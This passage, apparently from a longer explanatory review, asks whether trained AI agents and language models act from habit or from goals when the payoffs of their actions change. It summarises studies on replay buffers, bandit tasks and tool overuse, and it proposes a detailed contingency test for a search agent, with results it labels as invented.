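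Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, ran a simplified version of the test on PlaNet and DreamerV2, two agents that learn a model of their environment from images. Neither adapted to the changed reward. Both learned from a replay buffer, a store of past experience that still contained visits to T1 from when the reward there was 4. When the experimenters cleared the buffer, DreamerV2 learned the new reward at T1 but forgot the rewards everywhere else.

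#### Old experience that outweighs new

A full replay buffer can imitate an overtraining effect, just as averaging over a long history can make a subject slow to adjust without any habit. Suppose an agent predicts the reward at T1 by averaging every visit in its buffer, with N old visits worth 4 and n new ones worth 1. The prediction is

(4N + n) / (N + n)

If we ignore distance, the agent prefers T2 only when this value falls below 2, which happens when n is greater than 2N. Longer training on the first task should therefore delay the change. This is a prediction from the mechanism, because neither van Seijen and colleagues nor Wan and colleagues compared short and long training on that task.

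Later work fixed much of the problem. Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, deleted old experiences only near each new one, which let PlaNet and DreamerV2 adapt while keeping what they had learned about other places. Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, got a similar improvement by giving the agent separate models for different parts of the environment. They also made the test harder with random rewards and, in one version, a zone around T1 that became slippery after the change. The slippery zone is the only part of this work that changes what the agent's moves cause, and the change is slight.

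The 2020 and 2022 results therefore no longer hold as a judgment on planning agents. They remain a useful warning that an agent can fail to adjust because its memory is out of date, without having formed a habit.

Preferences can also outlast the training that produced them. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents learned to pursue objects with certain features and were then trained on a different goal. They still valued features from the first goal, even when those features were irrelevant to the second. This looks like a goal surviving a change of reward, but agents would behave the same way if the later training had never corrected their old preference.

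### Language models when payoffs change

Most experiments on language models keep the weights fixed and let the model learn from its context. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) asked three models to choose between two planets to collect coins. In each 100-round game, the prompt listed the results of every earlier round. In one condition, both planets paid out 25 percent of the time, so the choice did not affect the chance of a payout.

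People in an earlier experiment split their choices about evenly. With the least random setting for producing answers, the models mostly stuck to one planet:

| Model | Games in which it chose one planet at least 80% of the time | Chance of switching after a round without coins |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 97% | 3% |
| Gemini-2.5 | 95% | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 9% |

At the least random setting, a model always gives its most probable answer, so a slight preference can become a constant choice. Adding randomness made the models switch more often, but most still tended to repeat their previous choice. The models also nearly always chose planet X first, and an early win there favored choosing it again.

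The models lost nothing by staying with the same option, because any player would collect about 25 rewards per game. But the experimenters had not trained them on this game. If a trained agent keeps choosing an option after the contingency falls to zero, the experimenter therefore has to compare it with an untrained copy before attributing this to training.

#### Reversals

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports a reversal test of Centaur, a language model built to imitate human choices in psychology experiments. For 50 trials, one option gave a reward 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, and then the probabilities swapped. The difference in reward probability between the first option and the second went from 0.6 to −0.6, so a player who kept choosing the first would expect 10 rewards in the second half instead of 40.

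Centaur switched only weakly on average, and in some runs it did not switch. This is better evidence of rigidity than the planet game provides, because Centaur gave up rewards by not switching more. But it doesn't indicate habit, because fifty trials in the context are not extended training. A model that rarely tries the other option also may not detect that the option has improved.

In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), GPT-4o played the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, in which players sort cards by a hidden rule that changes without warning. It made more errors by sticking to the old rule than errors of other kinds. Some of these errors are unavoidable, because a player learns that the rule has changed only after applying the old one and being told it is wrong.

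In the reversal task of *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026), the correct response to every stimulus swaps between left and right after 15 to 32 trials. Comparing shorter and longer blocks would be a small test of the effect of practice within the context. But sessions contain 10 to 16 blocks, and frequent reversals may keep a model sensitive to changes in the correct response, as they may have done for the volunteers in the space-bar task.

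#### Changes that nobody announces

Current models do better, but they still miss changes. In *AdaExploreBench*, Wang, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models cases from fields such as healthcare and cybersecurity and asked them to choose one of four actions for each. A hidden rule determined the best action, and the models could investigate it by inventing cases and seeing what each action would earn. Partway through, the rule changed without notice, replacing one relevant feature with another and reversing the effect of a third.

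On a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect choice scores 100, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67 and GPT-6 Sol scored 62. When the experimenters removed the change, scores rose by 6.2 points on average and by 14.7 points for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, while GPT-6 Sol's score stayed almost the same. Most of the models' errors therefore had other causes, mainly the difficulty of finding the rule in the first place.

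Some models rarely checked whether the rule had changed. GPT-6 Luna, which scored 35, repeated fewer than one of its earlier investigations per game after the change and identified about 10 percent of what had changed. More checking did not guarantee a higher score, since DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash repeated about 16 and still scored below Gemini 3.8 Flash, which repeated about 10. But a model that never checks may keep following the old rule because it does not know the rule has changed, like the volunteers who pressed in every second and never received a free coin.

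Telling an agent about a change in its environment separates failures caused by not knowing about it from failures with other causes. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) describes agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. The experimenters took a strategy that had succeeded and changed the environment so that one of its assumptions no longer held, though the task could still be solved, and performance fell. When the instructions disclosed the change, the agents recovered a substantial fraction of the loss across models, so much of the original failure came from not knowing. The remaining loss could come from habit or from the greater difficulty of finding another way to do the task.

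Agents may also explore less than people. In *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), people tried more varied strategies across repeated games, while agents more often reused strategies that had worked before. This makes agents more likely to discover late that what an action earns has changed, but it isn't evidence of habit, because reusing a successful strategy is sensible until something changes.

### Unneeded tool calls and the missing experiment

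The question arose for artificial agents from the case of an agent that was trained to search a document store and keeps searching when it already has the answer. A literature search found no study of models trained by reinforcement learning that tested such search calls by changing what they earn. Counting unnecessary calls would not be enough to show habit, because an agent might search to check its answer, and if searching carries no penalty it has no reason to stop.

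Wang, Lai and colleagues cite 2026 work on agents whose tools become unreliable or change in cost, and describe it as testing how agents replan a task. An unreliable tool weakens the contingency between calling it and getting a useful result, but it also takes that result away, so a drop in calls would be as hard to interpret as a drop in lever pressing during extinction.

The table sets out how near the main experiments come to a contingency degradation test that could reveal an effect of practice.

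| Experiment | Where the agent could adapt | What changed | Rewards regardless of the action? | Amount of earlier training varied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schulz, first experiment | Weights | Rewards stopped depending on the answer, and one answer cost more | Yes, for the yoked copies | No |
| van Seijen and colleagues; Wan and colleagues | Weights and replay buffer | One goal lost value | No | No |
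| Wang, Ward and Zhang, equal payoffs | Context | Nothing | Yes, from the start | No |
| *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* | Context | The better option became the worse one | No | No |
| *AdaExploreBench* | Context | The hidden rule | No | No |
| Moskovitz and colleagues | Weights | The lever stopped paying | No | Yes, 100 to 2,000 trials |

The same search found no experiment with "yes" in both of the last two columns. Schulz and Scheuber audited 43 studies and found only two, one of them Schulz's, in which a language model's rewards and failures alone produced a lasting change, with no description of the intended state. They chose studies on psychiatric topics, so they could have missed work on habits published under another name. But the two parts of such an experiment already exist separately, in Schulz's yoked copies and in the simulated lever of Moskovitz and colleagues.

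## Running a contingency test on a trained AI agent

A full contingency test of a trained agent is still only a proposal. A search agent is a convenient test case. It answers questions and can call a search tool, and each question has one document that contains the answer.

### Training the copies

The experimenter starts by naming the means and its outcome. The means is a call to the search tool, and the outcome is the arrival of the needed document. The reward for a correct answer is a separate event, because the agent can sometimes answer correctly without the document and sometimes fail with it. The contingency is therefore

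ΔP = P(document | search) − P(document | no search)

During training, the document arrives only after a search, so ΔP is 1 if the tool always works.

The next step is to save copies of the agent's weights before training, soon after its accuracy levels off, and again after much longer training. The untrained copy is necessary because models differ greatly in how readily they search. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) let seven models decide whether to search the web while describing entities mentioned in real chat logs. Mistral3.1-24B searched in 0 percent of cases and Llama3.2-3B in 100 percent.

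Copies from the middle of training are worth keeping too, because more training doesn't always mean more tool calls. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, found that unnecessary tool use grew steadily when training rewarded only correct answers. In *VerlTool* (2025), agents learned to search more, but their calls to a database tool fell after a few dozen training steps as they memorized what it would return. *WebSeer* (2025) describes a search agent that used its tools too little at first, then too much, and more sensibly after reinforcement learning. An experimenter who saved only two copies could mistake one of these changes for the effect of practice on habit.

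Each search should also slightly reduce the agent's reward from the start of training, so that a useless search is a loss. Schulz deducted 0.2 from his models' reward for one answer to represent the effort of pressing for an animal. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, told some agents that each call would lose them 0.05, against a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Suppose a search agent loses 0.05 per call and answers 90 percent of questions correctly with the document and 30 percent without it. The document is then worth 0.6, and searching increases the expected reward only when 0.6 × ΔP is greater than 0.05, or ΔP is above about 0.08.

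The penalty should be the same for every tool call, necessary or not. *Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead penalized agents 0.5 for each call that a second model judged unnecessary. This is a good way to prevent useless calls, but it trains the agent to recognize when it needs a tool, the ability the contingency test is supposed to measure.

### Delivering the document without a search

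In the test, the needed document arrives in every episode whether or not the agent searches, and the search tool still returns it, so ΔP is zero. But a second copy of a document is worth nothing to the agent, whereas a rat can still eat a second pellet. If the document is already in the prompt when the agent decides whether to search, the agent is like a rat that is already full, and a drop in calls may show only that it has no use for another copy.

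The experimenter can avoid this by delivering the document just after the agent's first action, whatever that action is. The agent must then choose before it has the document, and its only good reason to skip the search is that it expects the document to come anyway. Stopping is therefore stronger evidence of goal-directed control in this version. Persistence is stronger evidence of habit when the document is already in the prompt, because the agent has nothing to predict.

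The agent's weights stay fixed during the test, so it has to discover the change from its context, and forced pauses let it do that. Each scored episode should follow a few lead-in episodes in the same conversation, in which the search tool appears in the prompt but doesn't work. In these lead-in episodes, the document arrives anyway, the agent answers, and a message tells it whether it was right. Training should include similar interruptions in which no document arrives.

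A control condition gives the agent a useless document for free, because any extra block of text might distract the agent or make it search less. This document serves the same purpose as the second food in the rat experiments. Zhang and colleagues made such documents simply by taking paragraphs that belonged to other questions. The models whose judgments they recorded classified these paragraphs as useless 97 to 100 percent of the time, so an agent is unlikely to confuse them with the document it needs.

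The number of actions allowed per episode must also stay the same. When Zhang and colleagues told three small models that they had eight actions, the models mostly answered on the eighth. When allowed 16, the models moved their answers to the sixteenth and made roughly twice as many calls to a search tool that had stopped working. Because the total number of calls can depend on this limit, it is better to count the episodes in which the agent searches at all.

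Each scored episode should begin a new conversation with its own lead-in, so that one episode cannot influence the next. In a second test, the experimenter can continue training while the document arrives even without a call, and count how many updates it takes for calls to fall by half. For this test, the experimenter should reset the running averages that the training procedure keeps and standardize the scale of the weights, as Schulz did, because either could change how fast a copy learns.

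### Asking the agent what a search does

The experimenter also needs to know whether the agent has noticed the change. Asking it during the episode could alter what it does next. Zhang and colleagues put their questions to the agent in a scratch copy of the conversation, which it never saw again. In a contingency test, the experimenter could use a scratch copy to ask the agent how likely the document is to arrive with a search and without one. The difference between the two answers is the agent's reported ΔP.

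Even if an agent accurately reports that its tool calls no longer help, we still don't know what drives those calls. Zhang and colleagues gave agents a search tool that had stopped returning anything useful. On 284 questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged five results in a row useless, but it then stopped and answered on only one. When the researchers forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 right. They also asked the agents to estimate their chances of success if they continued and if they answered at once. Llama-3.1-8B's own estimates favored answering at 595 points, but it answered at only 32 of them.

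This gap between judgment and action resembles that of the patients who kept pressing a key they knew made no difference, but it is weak evidence of habit. Zhang and colleagues did not vary how long the agents had practiced, and a search tool that stops working is closer to extinction than to free outcomes. They also tested Search-R1, an agent that other researchers had trained to search by reinforcement learning. When the tool failed, Search-R1 kept searching until its budget ran out on 45 percent of questions, but no briefly trained copy was available for comparison.

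### An invented example

Suppose an experimenter trains a search agent and saves a short-training copy and a long-training copy. Each copy plays 200 scored episodes in which it can get the document only by searching, and 200 in which the document is already in the prompt. The results in this example are invented. The table gives the share of episodes with at least one search, and standard errors are in parentheses. A standard error is how far an observed value typically falls from the true one by chance.

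| Copy | Document only from a search | Document supplied | Fall in calls | Response ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short training | 0.95 (0.015) | 0.20 (0.028) | 0.75 (0.032) | 0.83 (0.020) |
| Long training | 0.97 (0.012) | 0.85 (0.025) | 0.12 (0.028) | 0.53 (0.008) |

The response ratio is the one from the space-bar experiments. For the two copies it is

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20) ≈ 0.83

0.97 / (0.97 + 0.85) ≈ 0.53

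A ratio of 0.5 would mean no change, so the long-training copy hardly adjusted. The standard error of a call rate p is √(p(1 − p)/200), which gives 0.028 for a rate of 0.20. For a response ratio with call rates b before and a after, it is approximately

√(a² × SE_b² + b² × SE_a²) / (a + b)²

The two ratios differ by 0.29, with a standard error of 0.022, so chance variation between episodes can't explain the difference. But both copies come from one training run, and another run might turn out differently. Schulz counted each pair of copies as one observation, however many times the copies had played. When he compared several starting models, he counted each model as one observation. For the same reason, the experimenter should repeat the training here. If the long-training copy adjusts less in all eight runs, an exact test gives p = 2/2⁸, or about 0.008. With five runs, the smallest possible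 p is about 0.06.

The long-training copy also loses very little by searching. It makes 170 useless calls in 200 episodes and loses 8.5 points, while correct answers earn about 180. A goal-directed agent should still avoid the loss, but an agent that is slightly unsure about the document could reasonably give up 0.05 points per search for reassurance.

#### Does the agent distrust the supplied document?

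An agent that distrusts the supplied document has a reason to search. Like any experienced subject facing a sudden change, the copy trained for longer has more reason for distrust. In training, it may have received 20,000 correct documents through searches and none without one.

The experimenter can test this by making the supplied document look exactly like a search result. Suppose the long-training copy's call rate then falls from 0.85 to 0.80. The fall has a standard error of 0.038, so its 95 percent interval runs from −0.02 to 0.12. The unfamiliar format could explain a small part of the persistence, but not most of the 0.65 gap between the two copies.

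An agent may also distrust the supplied document for reasons other than its format. The experimenter can also vary the number of lead-in episodes in which the supplied document proves correct, from none to 40. A distrustful agent should search less as more documents prove correct and more if some prove wrong, whereas habitual searching should change little in either case.

#### Does searching still help?

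The long-training copy might have learned to use documents only when they follow its own search. If so, it would answer badly from a supplied document, so it would be right to search. Wu and colleagues measured a tool's usefulness by running each model with the tool forbidden and again with it required. An experimenter can run the same comparison while supplying the document. If accuracy is 0.90 either way, a search adds nothing. If accuracy is 0.60 without a search and 0.90 with one, each search is worth 0.30 and carries a penalty of 0.05, so the experimenter can't infer habit from continued searching.

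An agent may also call a tool because it underestimates how well it would do without one. Zeng and colleagues had models answer each math question 1,024 times without tools to measure how often they could solve it alone. On questions that Qwen3-8B got right more than 90 percent of the time without tools, it still made about 2.2 tool calls per question when it had them. They attribute this to models misjudging their own knowledge. In the search example, the experimenter could have the scratch copy estimate the agent's chance of answering correctly from the supplied document, then compare that estimate with the agent's actual accuracy when it cannot search.

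#### Does any extra text reduce searching?

The control with a useless document mainly helps to interpret the short-training copy. If that copy's call rate stays near 0.95 when the free document is useless, its drop to 0.20 must depend on getting the document it needs. If its call rate falls to 0.30 whether the free document is useful or useless, the copy probably searches less whenever its prompt contains a document, and the test gives no evidence that it is sensitive to the contingency. The comparison with the long-training copy would then show only that long training made the agent harder to distract.

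### Told copies, forecasts and silenced pathways

Schulz and Scheuber propose a similar experiment that uses devaluation. It would test in an artificial agent whether compulsive behavior comes from weak goal-directed control or from excessive habit. They have not run the experiment.

In one design, two identical copies of an agent earn rewards for responding to cues, one over a short training period and the other over a long one. The experimenter then makes the outcome worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agents it is now worthless. The agents get no feedback during the test.

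Schulz and Scheuber derive different predictions from the two explanations. If habit is the cause, only the long-training copy should keep responding, and it should retain the information about which response earned which outcome. Blocking the link from cue to response inside the network should make it sensitive to the contingency again. If weak goal-directed control is the cause, both copies should keep responding, their information about outcomes should be poor, and blocking the link should not restore sensitivity.

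These predictions apply to a contingency test with small changes. In the search example, a habitual agent should keep searching only after long training, and its scratch copy should report that the document arrives without a search. Blocking the link from the question to the search call should lower the agent's call rate toward that of the short-training copy.

#### A copy that only reads about the training

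A *told copy* is the agent before training, with a description of the training history in its context. For the search agent, the description would state that in thousands of episodes the document came only from searches, and that each search carried a penalty of 0.05. The told copy takes the same test with supplied documents. If it searches in about 85 percent of episodes, knowing the history is enough to produce the persistence. The persistence would then look more like reasonable doubt that the contingency has changed than a trained response. If it searches in about 20 percent, long training had an effect that reading the description did not.

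Schulz and Scheuber also require the told copy to show first, on a separate task, that it can use such a description, because a small model might ignore it. They warn that a history may affect a model differently when it is in the context than when it has been trained into the weights. If the told copy doesn't persist, that is therefore moderate evidence that the response came from training.

#### Predictions by other models

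Language models are trained on text about overtrained rats, so an agent may act habitual because that text describes practiced subjects as habitual. To test for this, Schulz and Scheuber would ask at least two models from other developers to predict the result, once for a person and once for a model, using several wordings of the question. The experimenter decides in advance how close a prediction must be to count as a match.

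They tried this on an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 scored higher on an anxiety questionnaire after reading about traumatic events, then lower after reading a relaxation text. Three models from other developers predicted the direction and size of both changes, so the original result can't show whether GPT-4 had entered an anxiety-like state or had continued the text in a predictable way.

Other models would probably predict the invented search results too, since many textbooks cover overtraining effects. Schulz and Scheuber would then not count the match as evidence that the agent shares a human process. Their rule matters less for a narrower claim about why one agent searches. The long-training and short-training copies differ in their weights but not in what they read during the test, and Schulz and Scheuber recommend the told copy for such differences.

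#### Blocking the link from cue to response

Schulz and Scheuber consider the blocking test the most informative because it changes the network while the input stays the same, so a prediction based on the input can't account for the result. The closest test so far is the simulated lever experiment by Moskovitz and colleagues, in which removing the default network weakened the effect of long training.

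An ordinary language model has no separate habit network to remove. Schulz and Scheuber acknowledge that current models rarely have such distinct parts. An experimenter could look for internal activity that grows with practice and precedes a search, then suppress it. If that activity drives the habit, the agent should stop making useless searches but keep searching when it needs a document. If it stops searching altogether, the experimenter has disabled the tool call and learned little about habit.

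### Habit or an agent that wants to search

Even if the long-training copy passes all these checks, it may keep searching because it has come to value searching itself, after training rewarded thousands of episodes that contained a search. The agent would then be goal-directed, but its goal would be the search rather than the document. Free documents would not break the contingency between its action and that goal, because it would still have to search to achieve it.

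For an agent that values searching itself, ΔP measured with searches as the outcome is still 1, and an experimenter who calls it habitual would be wrong about its motive. A habitual agent searches in the situation where searching was rewarded, whereas an agent that values searching would look for opportunities to search in new situations and might give up other things for them.

In reinforcement learning, a habit can also be a high stored value for an action, so "valuing the search" needs a more exact definition. A stored value applies to one action in one situation and can only make that action more likely. An agent values the search as an outcome if it will choose other actions, including ones that training never rewarded, because they lead to a search.

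#### Behavior that fits both explanations

*Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared models that learned to answer questions about images using tools. One model trained first with direct rewards for tool calls, then with rewards only for correct answers. In the second stage, it still made about three to five calls per question, while a model that trained only on correct answers stayed near one. The extra calls might come from a habit or from a value that the first stage attached to tools, or they might have helped the model to answer.

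Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, found behavior closer to valuing a means. GPT-OSS-20B had to move through a grid to a goal square, and in some grids it needed a key to open a door. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the agent still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs. In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a useless key on it. The agent picked up the key 67.3 percent of the time, while an agent with no preference would be expected to do so 50 percent of the time.

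The grids differed, so a fixed sequence of moves can't explain why the agent picked up the key. But the researchers had not trained the agent to collect keys, and the prompt explained what keys and doors were. The agent may have picked up the key in case it needed to open a door, or because keys are usually useful in the games described in its training text. The experiment shows how to look for a preference for a means, but not that training on a means creates that preference.

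#### An unfamiliar route to the same search

The most direct way to separate the explanations is to remove the usual search command and provide another route to the same search. For example, the agent might have to write its query to a file and run another program to process it. The document is still in the prompt, so the search remains useless. An agent that values searching should take the new route often, whereas a habitual agent should rarely take it, because no reward has linked that route to the question.

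The experimenter first has to check that the agent can use the new route. In episodes without a supplied document, the long-training copy should use it nearly as often as the old command. If the copy uses the new route in 90 percent of those episodes but in only 10 percent of episodes with the document supplied, then it can use the route and skips it when there is no need for it. Its continued use of the old command when the document is supplied would then look like habit.

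Frequent use of the new route would be harder to interpret. A language model may treat the new route as another kind of search, so a general habit of looking things up before answering could transfer to it. The experimenter can make this less likely by adding steps that look nothing like a search, such as choosing between two rooms at the start of an episode. Both rooms provide the document, but only one has a search tool. An agent that consistently chooses the room with the tool is acting to get the tool.

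#### Rising costs

The experimenter can also raise the cost of a search from 0.05 to 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.80, announcing each change in a message. An agent that values a search at 0.20 should search while the cost is below 0.20 and stop when it is above. A habit has no such threshold, but any agent might suppress a habit once the cost is high enough, so a drop in searching at high costs fits either goal-directed or habitual behavior.

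The test is more informative when the experimenter raises the penalty on both routes. An agent that values searching at 0.20 should give up the familiar command and the unfamiliar route at about the same penalty, once the experimenter allows for the effort of the extra steps. A habitual agent should keep using the familiar command at high penalties and rarely use the other route, even when its penalty is low.

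Language models don't always respond sensibly to an announced cost. When Zhang and colleagues stated a price of 0.05 per call, their three smaller models did no better than when given only the number of actions allowed. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered almost every question regardless of the evidence it had found. Before running this test, the experimenter should check that each copy stops searching when the document is worth 0.6 and a search costs 0.80.

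#### Changing the cue

A habit depends on the situation, so changing the situation should weaken it. The closest evidence that training can link a tool call to an irrelevant cue comes from Yang and colleagues, who trained an agent with search and programming tools on 500 factual questions and 500 math problems. Each factual question carried a tag that looked like a reference to a web index. After training, they added the tag to grade-school math problems, for which a search is useless. The agent's search rate was 40.1 percent with the tag and 0.9 percent without it. For an agent trained without the tag, the rates were 1.5 percent with it and 0.1 percent without it.

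When Yang and colleagues marked the factual questions with tags that suggested programming, the search rate rose by at most 3.5 points. A simple link between stimulus and response should form with any cue that reliably accompanies a rewarded search, so repetition alone does not explain why the web tag triggered searches. The agent may have treated the web tag as a hint to look something up, since the tag had been a good sign in training that a search would help. The experiment is not a contingency test, because Yang and colleagues did not vary the amount of training or change what a search earned.

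An experimenter could combine the tag with free documents by tagging a random half of the training questions, so that the tag carries no information about whether a search helps. The search tool has to work on both halves, because the tag would become informative again if only the tagged questions had a working tool that the agent had practiced with. The experimenter can instead change the general layout of the prompt between training and test, which gives the agent no information about the value of a search. When the document is supplied, a habit tied to the old layout should weaken in the new one, while an agent that values searching should keep searching.

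The table lists what each explanation predicts when the document is supplied. All the tests are proposals, and the last column gives the nearest result so far.

| Test | If searching is a habit | If the agent values searching | Nearest result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only an unfamiliar route to a search | Few searches | Many searches | Arghal and colleagues: an agent favored a path with a useless key |
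| Choice between a room with a search tool and one without | No preference | Prefers the room with the tool | The same two-path grid |
| Rising cost on both routes | Persists only on the familiar route | Gives up both at a similar cost | Zhang and colleagues: models respond unevenly to stated costs |
| New prompt layout | Fewer searches | About as many searches | Yang and colleagues: a tag triggered useless searches |
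| Searches that run automatically | Calls continue | Calls fall if the agent wants searches to happen | None found |

In the last test, the system runs a search in every episode before the agent acts. This breaks the contingency between the agent's call and the occurrence of a search, just as free documents broke the contingency between the call and the document. An agent that wants searches to happen should stop calling. An agent that wants to make the call itself will keep calling, because the automatic search doesn't give it what it wants, so it will look habitual in this test. The unfamiliar route can't distinguish an agent that values one particular command from a habitual one, because the new route doesn't include that command. The room choice can, because an agent that values the command should prefer the room where it is available, while a habit that starts only when a question appears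 should not affect a choice made before then.
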